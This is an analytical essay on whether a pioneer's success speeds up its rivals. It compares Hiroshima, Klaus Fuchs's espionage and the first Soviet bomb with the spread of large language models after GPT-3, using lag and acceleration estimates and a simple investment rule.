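# How a first mover's success lowers the barriers for rivals

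## The claim that building first changes nothing, and how it can be tested

The first actor to make a powerful technology work rarely remains the only one to have it. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. The American company OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and within two years several other companies had models as good or better. The first actor to make a technology work is called the first mover, or pioneer, and one that later makes the same or an equivalent technology work is called a follower, or rival.

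People who build dangerous technologies often argue that their work makes no difference, because a rival would have the technology just as soon without it. This is the no-difference claim. But pioneers help their rivals, usually without meaning to. If they help a lot, they are defending their work by citing a rival whom that work brought closer to the technology. How much they help depends on facts about particular bombs and AI models.

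### The weapons and the models

A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and in a compact enough mass of the right material this chain reaction runs away in about a millionth of a second. Getting that material is the hard part, because most natural uranium is of a kind that can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb-maker must either separate out the rare kind or make plutonium in a reactor, and both take a large industry.

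A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses fusion, the joining of light hydrogen nuclei. Fusion needs extreme heat and pressure, which a fission bomb inside the weapon supplies, so in practice a country masters fission first. The largest hydrogen bombs have exploded with hundreds of times the force of the Hiroshima bomb or more, and a single one could destroy a major city. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work to continue on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", as he put it in a statement that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. Writers at the time often called it the "Super".

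A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It contains a neural network, which is made up of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that set those strengths. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Everything the model has learned ends up in the weights, so anyone who copies the file containing them has the model.

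Training compute is the amount of calculation this process uses. For the most advanced models, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Researchers use training compute as a rough proxy for how capable a model is. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* sets a minimum of 10^23 arithmetic operations for a model "like GPT-3", but notes that a careless developer can waste any amount. Compute is also the most visible difference between leaders and followers. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI.

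A developer that has trained a model can release it as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights. Others can then reuse, modify and adapt it, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Or the developer can keep the weights and sell access through an interface, usually an application programming interface (API). The customer sends text to the model on the developer's computers and gets back its answers, which can be valuable to a competitor.

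### A nuclear statement and an AI statement

In the autumn of 1949, shortly after the first Soviet fission test, the American government debated in secret whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, ended their November 23 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense by saying that an American decision to hold back "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere."

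The Chiefs wrote only that the hydrogen bomb "may likewise be within the capability of the USSR," without saying when. They did not need a date, because their main argument was that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable," and that argument applies whenever the Soviets get the weapon. The memorandum does not address whether American work would help them get it sooner.

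The AI statement makes a stronger claim about timing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable. If one company does not build powerful AI, he writes, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He also calls the creation of such systems "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor, which is a different claim because something can be inevitable and still be decades away.

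This reasoning shapes what companies do. The newspaper Dawn (2026) reported that Anthropic weakened a safety pledge in February 2026, and would now feel free to release a model that might be dangerous if a competitor had nearly caught up. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but the limits he proposed depend on companies acting together, as Umoh noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026). His proposal therefore doesn't contradict the narrower claim that one actor stopping alone would change nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers have the same fear about their country, that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

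### Just as soon as what?

The phrase "just as soon" hides a choice of comparison. It can mean as soon as the pioneer has the technology now, or as soon as the rival has it now. Three dates make the difference plain. Call the pioneer's own date P. T(build) is the date on which the follower succeeds if the pioneer builds, and T(abstain) is the date on which it succeeds if the pioneer never does. With several rivals at work, take whichever arrives earliest in each case. Then:

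- Lag = T(build) − P
- Acceleration = T(abstain) − T(build)

Lag is the time between the pioneer's success and the follower's, and anyone with reliable dates for both can calculate it. Acceleration is how much earlier the follower succeeds than T(abstain), the date it would have succeeded if the pioneer had abstained. Nobody can observe acceleration, because the pioneer did not abstain and T(abstain) is therefore hypothetical.

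The no-difference claim now comes apart into three versions.

According to the *same-time version*, the rival would have had the technology as early as the pioneer did, so T(abstain) equals P. Amodei's "nearly as fast" is a slightly weaker version that allows for a short delay.

The *no-effect version* holds that the rival succeeds on the same date whether the pioneer builds or abstains, so T(abstain) equals T(build) and acceleration is zero. A builder who says "I did not help them" is right only if this version is true.

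The *eventual version* holds only that the rival gets there at some date. The Joint Chiefs' sentence commits them to no more than that.

Suppose the pioneer succeeds in year 5 and the follower in year 9, a lag of four years. If the pioneer had abstained, the follower might still have succeeded in year 9, because it had been working independently all along. It might also have taken until year 12, or never succeeded, perhaps because nobody there would have paid for something that looked like a gamble.

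| Follower's date if the pioneer abstains | Lag | Acceleration | Same-time version | No-effect version | Eventual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 | 4 years | 0 | false | true | true |
| Year 12 | 4 years | 3 years | false | false | true |
| Never | 4 years | unlimited | false | false | false |

The lag column has the same value in every row because lag is calculated only from the history in which the pioneer did build, and all three cases share that history. Knowing both dates exactly is therefore not enough to tell which row is true.

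A short lag between the pioneer's success and the rival's doesn't show whether building first made a difference either. The rival may have been nearly finished already, which favors the claim that it made none. It is equally possible that the pioneer's success helped the rival so much that years of work shrank to months.

Acceleration, if someone could establish it, would refute only some versions of the claim. Any positive figure refutes the no-effect version. It also refutes the same-time version, since a follower that came second even with help would not have arrived at the same time without it. But the eventual version is consistent with an acceleration of three years, or even thirty. Only the result in the "never" row would refute it, and "never" is hard to believe for a weapon or product that many capable actors want.

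In the year 9 row, the pioneer gave the follower no help, but the same-time version is still false because the technology exists from year 5 with the pioneer and only from year 9 without it. In general, lag plus acceleration equals T(abstain) − P, the extra time the world would have gone without the technology had the pioneer stayed out. The same-time version requires that sum to be zero, so if there is a real lag, the pioneer's success must have slowed the follower down by the full length of the lag. That can happen in principle, for example if a rival drops its own project because it can buy the pioneer's product, but it is an odd thing for a builder to rely on.

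Do a few years matter if the rival arrives in the end? Amodei's essay implies that they do. He wants to deny autocracies advanced chips so that democracies gain a buffer of a few years, which they can "spend" on building more carefully. Someone who values such a buffer cannot rest a case for building on the eventual version alone. (Whether acceleration defeats the excuse as a moral argument depends on further premises.)

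### Putting a number on a history that did not happen

Estimates of acceleration exist, but they are imprecise. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to the next. It estimates a lag of seven months between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and a better model, Gopher, from Google's sister lab DeepMind. That estimate uses the date DeepMind produced Gopher, December 2020. DeepMind published the paper a year later, so counting from publication to publication gives nineteen months.

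To estimate acceleration, Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, used three methods to estimate when the field would otherwise have expected a model like GPT-3. Treating GPT-3 as an average system on the trend line of training compute gave June 2022. Allowing for the fact that leading systems are often well above the line gave July 2020, two months after the actual publication. The third method relied on one researcher's offhand remark that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early, which gave May 2021. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 percent respectively to get April 2021, eleven months after the actual publication.

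That measures how surprising GPT-3 was, which is evidence about T(abstain) but not a measurement of it. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to eighteen months. By that estimate, DeepMind's seven-month lag would have been six months longer without that knowledge, and it would have had its model around the middle of 2021.

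The range matters more than the midpoint because its two ends support different conclusions. If the first mover sped up its rival by only one month, the claim that building first changes nothing is close enough to true that few would dispute it. A speed-up of eighteen months, though, would be more than twice the lag. Cottier says he is very uncertain, and he could not tell whether the speed-up came from inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed.

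### Four channels

Given that last difficulty, it may be easier to test the claim by following each kind of help separately. A pioneer's work reaches a follower through four routes, or channels.

- Demonstration: a success shows everyone who hears of it that the thing is possible and worth its cost, which is feasibility information, and a rival can then commit money with less fear of failure.
- Theft: spies or insiders carry the pioneer's designs to the rival, or in AI the weights themselves.
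- Publication: the pioneer prints its methods or releases its tools, and the rival skips the work of finding them.
- Distillation: the rival trains its own model on the outputs of the pioneer's model, which it can do through a paid interface without ever holding the weights.

A rival can also succeed without any of these. In independent discovery, also called multiple discovery, two or more parties reach the same result without help from one another. If independent discovery fully explains a follower's success, acceleration is zero.

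Unlike a history that never happened, the channels through which a first mover helps its rivals leave evidence, such as a spy's confession, a design that matches too closely, or a line of borrowed code. The effects to be estimated are also smaller. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, took the settings for training its own large model from the published GPT-3 paper instead of searching for them, which Cottier estimates saved it about one month. Researchers can't simply add up such savings, though. A rival with both a stolen design and a published one would have lost little by lacking one of them, and blueprints do not help a government that has not yet decided the project is worth paying for.

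## What a success tells rivals: Hiroshima and the Soviet decision to build

A pioneer's success can affect whether a rival pays for a project, even if the pioneer keeps every technical detail secret. On August 6, 1945, anyone with a radio could learn that an atomic bomb worked. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet laboratory project into a national priority. Hiroshima clearly contributed to that decision, but it is harder to say what Stalin learned from the bombing that he did not already know.

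### What the news of a success contains

A pioneer's success shows most clearly that the technology is possible. It is weaker evidence that the technology is worth its cost, because the pioneer may have wasted its money. Outsiders also usually learn roughly which route works, since it is hard to use a machine in public without revealing what kind it is.

A success can convey one of these messages without the others. Concorde proved that an airline could carry passengers faster than sound, but its finances gave other manufacturers little reason to copy it.

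The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts the ways in which true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a bomb blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. He also discusses demonstrations as idea hazards, since merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else sets out to build one and succeeds.

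An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to something that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm for the effective ones, and pointing to one shortens that search. Secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. A Soviet physicist drew that inference in 1942 from the absence of fission research in Western journals. By 1945, physicists in many countries had known about fission for six years, so Hiroshima drew attention to an idea they already had. It singled out one weapon from the many projects that scientists were asking governments to fund.

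When a hostile state gets a powerful weapon, fear also makes its rivals want one more than before, even if they learn nothing new about how to build it or whether it can work. A government can be quite sure that a bomb is feasible, shelve the project, and revive it when an enemy has one.

Bostrom also considers the pioneer's own interest. If a country can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, developing new generations faster does not widen its lead and only gives both sides weapons that make war more destructive sooner. He suggests that a country already far ahead in conventional arms might do better not to rush to a fission bomb long before its enemies could build one.

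### When a rival decides to pay

A simple rule separates these effects. A rival invests when the probability of success, multiplied by the value of succeeding, exceeds the cost:

p × V > C

Suppose the weapon is worth 100 to the rival and the project costs 30. If the rival gives the project a 0.2 chance of success, its expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than the cost, so the rival spends the money elsewhere. After the pioneer succeeds, the rival raises its estimate to 0.9 (not 1, because its own engineers could still fail), and the expected value rises to 90. Without seeing any of the pioneer's designs, the rival now expects a gain of 60 instead of a loss of 10.

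Changes in the other two numbers can tip the decision as well.

| What the rival believes | Probability | Value | Cost | Expected value | Invests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pioneer's success | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | No |
| The thing is clearly possible | 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
| Odds unchanged, but an enemy now has it | 0.2 | 200 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Odds unchanged, but dead ends are known | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
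| Already gave it even odds beforehand | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 50 | Yes, without any demonstration |

If success is worth 100 and the project costs 30, a rival breaks even at a 0.3 probability of success. A demonstration that the project is feasible brings in only rivals that had put the probability below 0.3. A rival that already gave the project even odds would have been building anyway.

A pioneer's success may still change how much the rival spends. Under the rule, investment is a yes-or-no choice, but governments also choose its scale, from a laboratory with a few hundred people to an industry with several hundred thousand. A state that is nearly certain of success can justify building factories before the research is finished, or pursuing several methods at once in case one fails. The pioneer's success can therefore speed up a rival that has already decided to invest, as the Soviet Union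 had by 1945.

### Learning from someone else's gamble

Economists have studied this situation from the point of view of everyone who might go first. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) starts from the two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler can pull one arm whose payout she knows or another whose payout she doesn't. She can find out whether the unknown arm is better only by pulling it, and each time she does, she gives up what the safe arm would have paid.

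Bolton and Harris add more gamblers, who all face the same problem and learn everything the others learn by watching them play. Each is therefore tempted to leave the experimenting to others, which is the free-rider effect. An encouragement effect, by contrast, increases experimentation. A player who expects others to experiment later has a reason to experiment more now, because doing so brings forward the others' results.

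The encouragement effect exists only if there is more to learn after a first success. It can disappear in versions of the model where one success answers the question, because the pioneer gains nothing by watching others repeat it. An atomic explosion is close to that case, which leaves the temptation to wait.

It is harder to estimate how much a pioneer speeds up a rival when the rival is waiting to see how the pioneer fares. The pioneer's project then delays the rival's start but later speeds up its work, so the net effect could be a delay or an acceleration. Had the pioneer abstained, the rival might have stopped waiting and run the experiment itself. This does not describe the Soviet Union well, because the German army was the main obstacle to its project during the war.

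Bolton and Harris's model also leaves out threats between players, which matter for weapons. Its players learn from one another's results, but none is worse off because another wins. In an arms race, a rival's success is news that p has gone up and, because it is also a threat, a reason for V to go up.

### The four-minute mile

The best-known story about feasibility information comes from running. The Swedish runner Gunder Hägg ran a mile in 4:01.4 in July 1945, and nobody beat that time for almost nine years. On May 6, 1954, Roger Bannister ran 3:59.4 at Oxford. The Australian John Landy ran 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days later, on June 21, and others followed. Ten years later, Time's *Track & Field* concluded that the barrier had been "only mental after all." In terms of the investment rule, Bannister had raised every other runner's estimate of p.

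People now tell this story about AI companies. The technology blogger sriramk uses it to explain why the leading models are so close in ability. Epoch AI writes of "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough makes others realize they can do it too and work hard to copy it.

The running records do not support the story very well. Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) checked the results and found no surge of runners breaking four minutes after Bannister. Only Landy did it in the rest of the 1954 season, and three more runners did it in 1955, all in the same race, although motivational websites may put the number who followed Bannister within a year at 24. After two and a half years the total was ten.

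Landy's run is weak evidence of a mental barrier. It came 46 days after Bannister's, too soon for Landy to have become a world-class miler in between, and both men had already been chasing the mark. In his 1955 memoir, Bannister rejected the story that informed people had thought a four-minute mile impossible.

Records at other distances are more informative because, according to Science of Running, they stalled in the 1940s and fell in the 1950s even where there was no famous round-number time to beat.

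| Distance | Record that stood | Next record | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 meters | 1:46.6 (1939) | 1:45.7 (1955) | 1:44.3 (1962) |
| Mile | 4:01.4 (1945) | 3:59.4 (1954) | 3:54.5 (1958) |
| 5,000 meters | 13:58.2 (1942) | 13:57.2 (1954) | 13:35.0 (1957) |
| 10,000 meters | 29:35.4 (1944) | 29:28.2 (1949) | 28:30.4 (1956) |

The 1,500 meters is the best comparison because it is nearly the same race as the mile. A four-minute mile corresponds to about 3:42.2 over that distance, and nobody beat that time before Bannister's race. Somebody should have if runners were physically ready and held back only by fear of the four-minute mark. The record stood at 3:43.0 from 1944, and two runners equaled it, in 1947 and 1952. It is hard to believe that a time of 3:43.0 intimidated them.

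The article's explanation is that the Second World War stopped serious competition in most countries and killed or injured many athletes, and that people then returned to the sport and training improved. I find one of its arguments less convincing than the rest.

 

Hägg broke fourteen minutes for 5,000 meters in 1942, and nobody improved on his time for twelve years. Science of Running offers this as proof that breaking a barrier does not bring a rush of followers. But if the war caused the stall, it would have held other runners back whether or not Hägg had inspired them. Even so, the records as a whole point to a trend that the war interrupted, and Bannister was the first to reach four minutes in the mile when that trend resumed.

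Rivals who share the same training methods will arrive at about the same time even if they learn nothing from one another. In AI, sriramk attributes the clustering of models to intense competition, a common pool of ideas, and similar access to money and computers. These would produce short lags even without a demonstration effect.

### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

The Soviet case offers better evidence, because historians can compare what the government was doing before the demonstration with what it did afterwards.

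Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before Hiroshima. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes their early work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton studied chain reactions from 1939. They calculated that ten kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb, but their paper was still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941. The invasion largely stopped this research.

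That summer the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists, reported that a bomb was possible with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take a few years to build. A Soviet agent in London obtained the report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the Soviet side had assumed until then that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

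Yet the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that was years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence and police services, also suspected a trap, because the material from his British spies seemed too good to be true.

Further intelligence, this time about German work, helped change Stalin's mind. On September 28, 1942, he signed a directive setting up a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist from Leningrad, took charge. When he read the MAUD report late that year, he judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. A decree of February 11, 1943, established his institute, later named Laboratory No. 2, according to an editors' note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

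The project stayed small because Kurchatov struggled to recruit people in a country at war, where other work had priority. Holloway estimates that the project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. In May, the month Germany surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for 400 more people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory.

For almost four years before August 1945, Stalin's government had held a British statement that the bomb was feasible. It also had spies inside the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In late July, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman had himself told Stalin about the new weapon.

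### Two weeks in August

On August 8, two days after Hiroshima, Stalin received the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. According to the American record of the meeting, which appears in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, Stalin said that Soviet scientists had also tried to make a bomb but had not succeeded, and that they found the problem very difficult. When he remarked that the American project must have been expensive, Harriman gave him a figure for C, telling him that it had cost over two billion dollars and had required enormous installations.

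Stalin signed the decree on August 20. Its text, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), is mostly administrative, and the arrangements show how much had changed. Beria chaired a nine-member Special Committee that included two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Stalin moved Boris Vannikov from his post as minister of munitions to lead a new directorate that would run the laboratories and factories. The project got its own line in the state budget and an exemption from the usual registration of staff. No outside body could interfere in its work or even ask about it without special permission. The committee had ten days to propose which existing institutes and factories it would take over. The decree also ordered a search for uranium at home and abroad, and instructed Beria to organize more spying on foreign atomic work.

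In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved. About half were prospecting for uranium or mining it, many in Eastern Europe, and over 200,000 worked in construction. That count comes two years after the first Soviet test, so it overstates the workforce needed for the first bomb, but nothing in the May 1945 request suggests an effort of this size.

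Knowing which route had worked seems to have helped the Soviets less than one might expect. A June 1946 resolution, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), called for two bombs, one an analog of the American plutonium bomb and the other of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviets knew that both types worked, but much of what they knew about the designs came from spies, and they pursued every path to making the nuclear material, as the Americans had.

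### Proof that it worked, or proof that it mattered?

Stalin may have decided to build the bomb because Hiroshima convinced a doubting Soviet leadership that it was possible. Or the leaders may have already heard often enough that it was possible, and Hiroshima showed them the political value of such a weapon.

Beria's suspicions support the view that feasibility was the issue. A spy's report can be a plant, and scientists who want funding may be too hopeful, but nobody can fake the destruction of a city. Stalin's remark to Harriman about the difficulty of the problem also supports this view, though he had good reason to play down his own project to an American ambassador.

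One reason to think Hiroshima raised the bomb's political value is that Kurchatov had been persuaded since 1942 and still could not get the resources. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in its account of Holloway's book, Stalin, Beria and Molotov did not grasp the bomb's political role until Hiroshima. Holloway also told American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that the Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. In the investment rule, this raises V. Suppose Stalin had always given the project even odds but valued a bomb at only 50. The expected value would have been 25, below the cost of 30. If Hiroshima raised the value to 200, the expected value would have risen to 100 with no change in the odds.

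The timing of Stalin's decision does little to separate the two explanations. Had he launched the crash program as soon as Truman told him about the weapon, before anyone had used it, feasibility would look like the better explanation. He did not, but less than two weeks passed between that conversation and Hiroshima, so the delay is weak evidence.

The political reading seems stronger, because the Soviet government had held the MAUD report since 1941 and so already had expert opinion that a bomb could work. But the p that matters in the rule is that of the person who signs the decree, and Hiroshima probably raised Stalin's p as well.

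Both readings count against the no-effect version of the no-difference claim, because in both the American bomb set off the Soviet crash program. That version could hold only if Stalin was about to expand the project anyway once the war was over. The best evidence against this is the May 1945 request, which shows what the project's leaders were asking for when they knew that Germany was beaten. But they may have asked only for what they thought they could get, and might have asked for far more a year later. Even if the United States had abstained, the Soviet Union would not have been the only country pursuing a bomb, because Britain had decided in 1941 to make one. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without intelligence from the West, though more slowly, and he notes that without Hiroshima they would not have had the challenge it posed either. The American success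 therefore probably accelerated the Soviet bomb, but this evidence does not show by how many years.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. The scientists were astonished when they heard about Hiroshima on the BBC's six o'clock news. Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German nuclear project, did not believe it. He said some dilettante must have persuaded the Americans that this was an atomic bomb. By the nine o'clock bulletin the group had accepted that it was real, and they began to discuss how much material such a bomb would need. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Heisenberg was very unclear on the point, although Zeldovich and Khariton had worked out a figure four years earlier.

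Historians disagree about why. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew the answer and hid it so that Germany would not build a bomb. Others think he never worked it out, and Rudolf Peierls, his former assistant, said Heisenberg was bad at arithmetic. Holloway also describes a view in between, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort. His disbelief is even odder because nobody in Germany had worried more about the Americans building a bomb first, as Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

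If Heisenberg's surprise was genuine, he learned much more from Hiroshima about whether a bomb was feasible than Kurchatov did. By then the information could not affect any investment, because the German project was over and its scientists were prisoners. It might have mattered in 1942, when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed for a bomb. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious.

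## Stolen designs: Klaus Fuchs and the first Soviet bomb

When Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, spies had already given Igor Kurchatov information about how the American bombs worked. The most useful information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist who joined the British bomb project in 1941 and moved to the American one in late 1943. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a near copy of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki.

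Most people who have estimated the effect of the spying think it saved the Soviet project one to two years, but their agreement rests on little evidence. The estimate also leaves out the other ways the American project helped its rival.

### What the spies passed on

Max Perutz, a biologist who had learned physics from Fuchs in a wartime internment camp, described the thefts in the London Review of Books in 1987. From Britain, Fuchs could report little more than that a bomb was possible, how much of the rare kind of uranium it would need, and his calculations on separating that uranium. In New York in 1944 he worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through finely porous barriers. That August he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed their weapons. At one meeting nearby, he gave a courier the principle of the plutonium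 bomb, how to set it off, the type of core and the approximate amount of plutonium.

He also reported that plutonium has a high rate of spontaneous fission, meaning that some of its nuclei split by themselves and release neutrons. The simplest bomb fires one piece of material into another. With plutonium, the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart before much of the material had reacted. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the problem was totally new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test.

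Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to spy in the autumn of 1944. *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010) quotes a Soviet cable of November 12 recording that he had handed over a report on the laboratory and the names of its key staff. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, supplied sketches of the molds he made for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that make the shock reach every part of the plutonium at the same moment. The engineer Russell McNutt worked on the design of the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

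Having several sources mattered because Beria suspected that his spies' reports were a trap. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian Haynes calls the mix of spies at Los Alamos ideal for the Soviets. A single spy might exaggerate or be a double agent, but the Soviets could compare reports from a senior scientist, a junior one and a machinist.

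Not every spy contributed much. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who received a ten-year prison sentence, gave his contact about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium and a tenth of a milligram of another fissile isotope, which Dombey considers useful but hardly of major importance. The list of spies may still be incomplete, since historians identified a fourth one inside the American project, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

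### How Kurchatov and Beria used the material

Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory from 1946, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. The design had already worked twice, in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. They did not reproduce every part, since an exact copy would have cost more.

Kurchatov also used the intelligence to avoid dead ends. In a letter that the Carnegie Corporation of New York quotes, he told the official Mikhail Pervukhin that the intelligence had provided "very important guidelines for our research". The American program had built three plants for enriching uranium, each using a different process. Fuchs had worked on the process that proved far better than the others.

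A third use was to check the work of Soviet scientists against American results. Kurchatov shared some of the stolen material with Khariton but hid its origin from most of his staff. Many of them thought another Soviet group must be working on the same problems, and Kurchatov acquired a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

Beria trusted neither the spies nor the scientists. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test, he drove over to a physicist who had watched two American explosions in the Pacific three years earlier and asked whether this one had looked the same.

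The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in his replies to readers of *Why spy?* (2015) that the Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid all the work themselves. This checking reduces the time the thefts could have saved. Knowing the right answer in advance helps a team catch its errors, but the team still has to do the calculation or experiment.

### Where the one-to-two-year figure comes from

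In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), he added that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Fuchs's knowledge is a good reason to think the damage was serious, but it does not establish how many years the Soviets gained.

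Five months later, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) put the gain at at least 18 months. The congressional committee's staff based this figure on how much further along the American project would have been if it had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945.

The comparison is sensible but imperfect, because the Americans had uranium and an undamaged industry, so missing knowledge held them back more than it did the Soviets. The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. It had no proof that he had spied before then, and anything he brought with him came a year too late for the first test.

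Estimates from the Soviet side fall in the same range. Perutz reports that Russian physicists told Peierls, Fuchs's former chief, that Fuchs had saved them one to two years, and that a former head of East Germany's nuclear research institute put the figure at two. These people were closer to the work than Dean was, but Kurchatov had concealed the intelligence so well that many of his scientists learned of it only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. A physicist could therefore have used Fuchs's results for years without knowing it.

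National and professional pride may also affect what participants remember. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a bitter dispute in Russia over how much credit belongs to the scientists and how much to the intelligence services. According to the Carnegie Corporation, he believes the stolen secrets cut months or even years off the program. This estimate is less precise than Dean's figure and probably closer to what the evidence can support.

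Perutz is skeptical of all such numbers because research does not advance at a steady rate. German physicists never started a chain reaction in a reactor during the war, partly because they had mismeasured one vital quantity. Without Fuchs, a similar mistake might have delayed the Soviets by many more years.

Haynes argues that espionage let the Soviets build their bomb in a fraction of the time the American project took, and at a fraction of the cost and manpower. But the Soviet project took longer than the American one. The first American test came three years and nine months after President Roosevelt approved work on a bomb in October 1941. The Soviet test came four years after Stalin's decree, which followed at least two years of smaller-scale research. The Soviets started from a worse position, in a ruined country with little uranium, so the spies may well have saved them a lot of time.

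### Why Washington expected the bomb later

American forecasts made before August 1949 seem to offer an independent way to estimate how much the thefts helped the Soviet program. Steury (2005) traces these forecasts through the CIA's reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. They contrast oddly with Kurchatov's own first schedule, which Holloway describes.

| Forecast | Date of the first Soviet bomb |
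|---|---|
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA, December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| CIA, July 1948, repeated August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| Kurchatov's first schedule | 1947 |
| Actual test | August 29, 1949 |

The test came almost four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable, but about two years after the date Kurchatov had first promised. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss Kurchatov's date.

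The spies deserve only part of the credit for the four years. Steury lists espionage among the things the analysts failed to allow for, along with published information, German scientists, and the Soviets' certainty that a bomb could work. But the analysts based their forecasts mainly on uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed very little usable ore in Soviet territory, and they thought this shortage canceled out any benefit from spying.

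The analysts kept trusting the surveys despite having evidence that they were wrong. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside the nuclear industry, and the amount implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

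### Did drawings or plutonium set the pace?

The main argument that the spies saved little time is that a bomb project can't finish before its slowest part does. Wellerstein points out that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the nuclear material, and that the Soviets had to figure out most of that themselves, despite having some stolen information about the processes.

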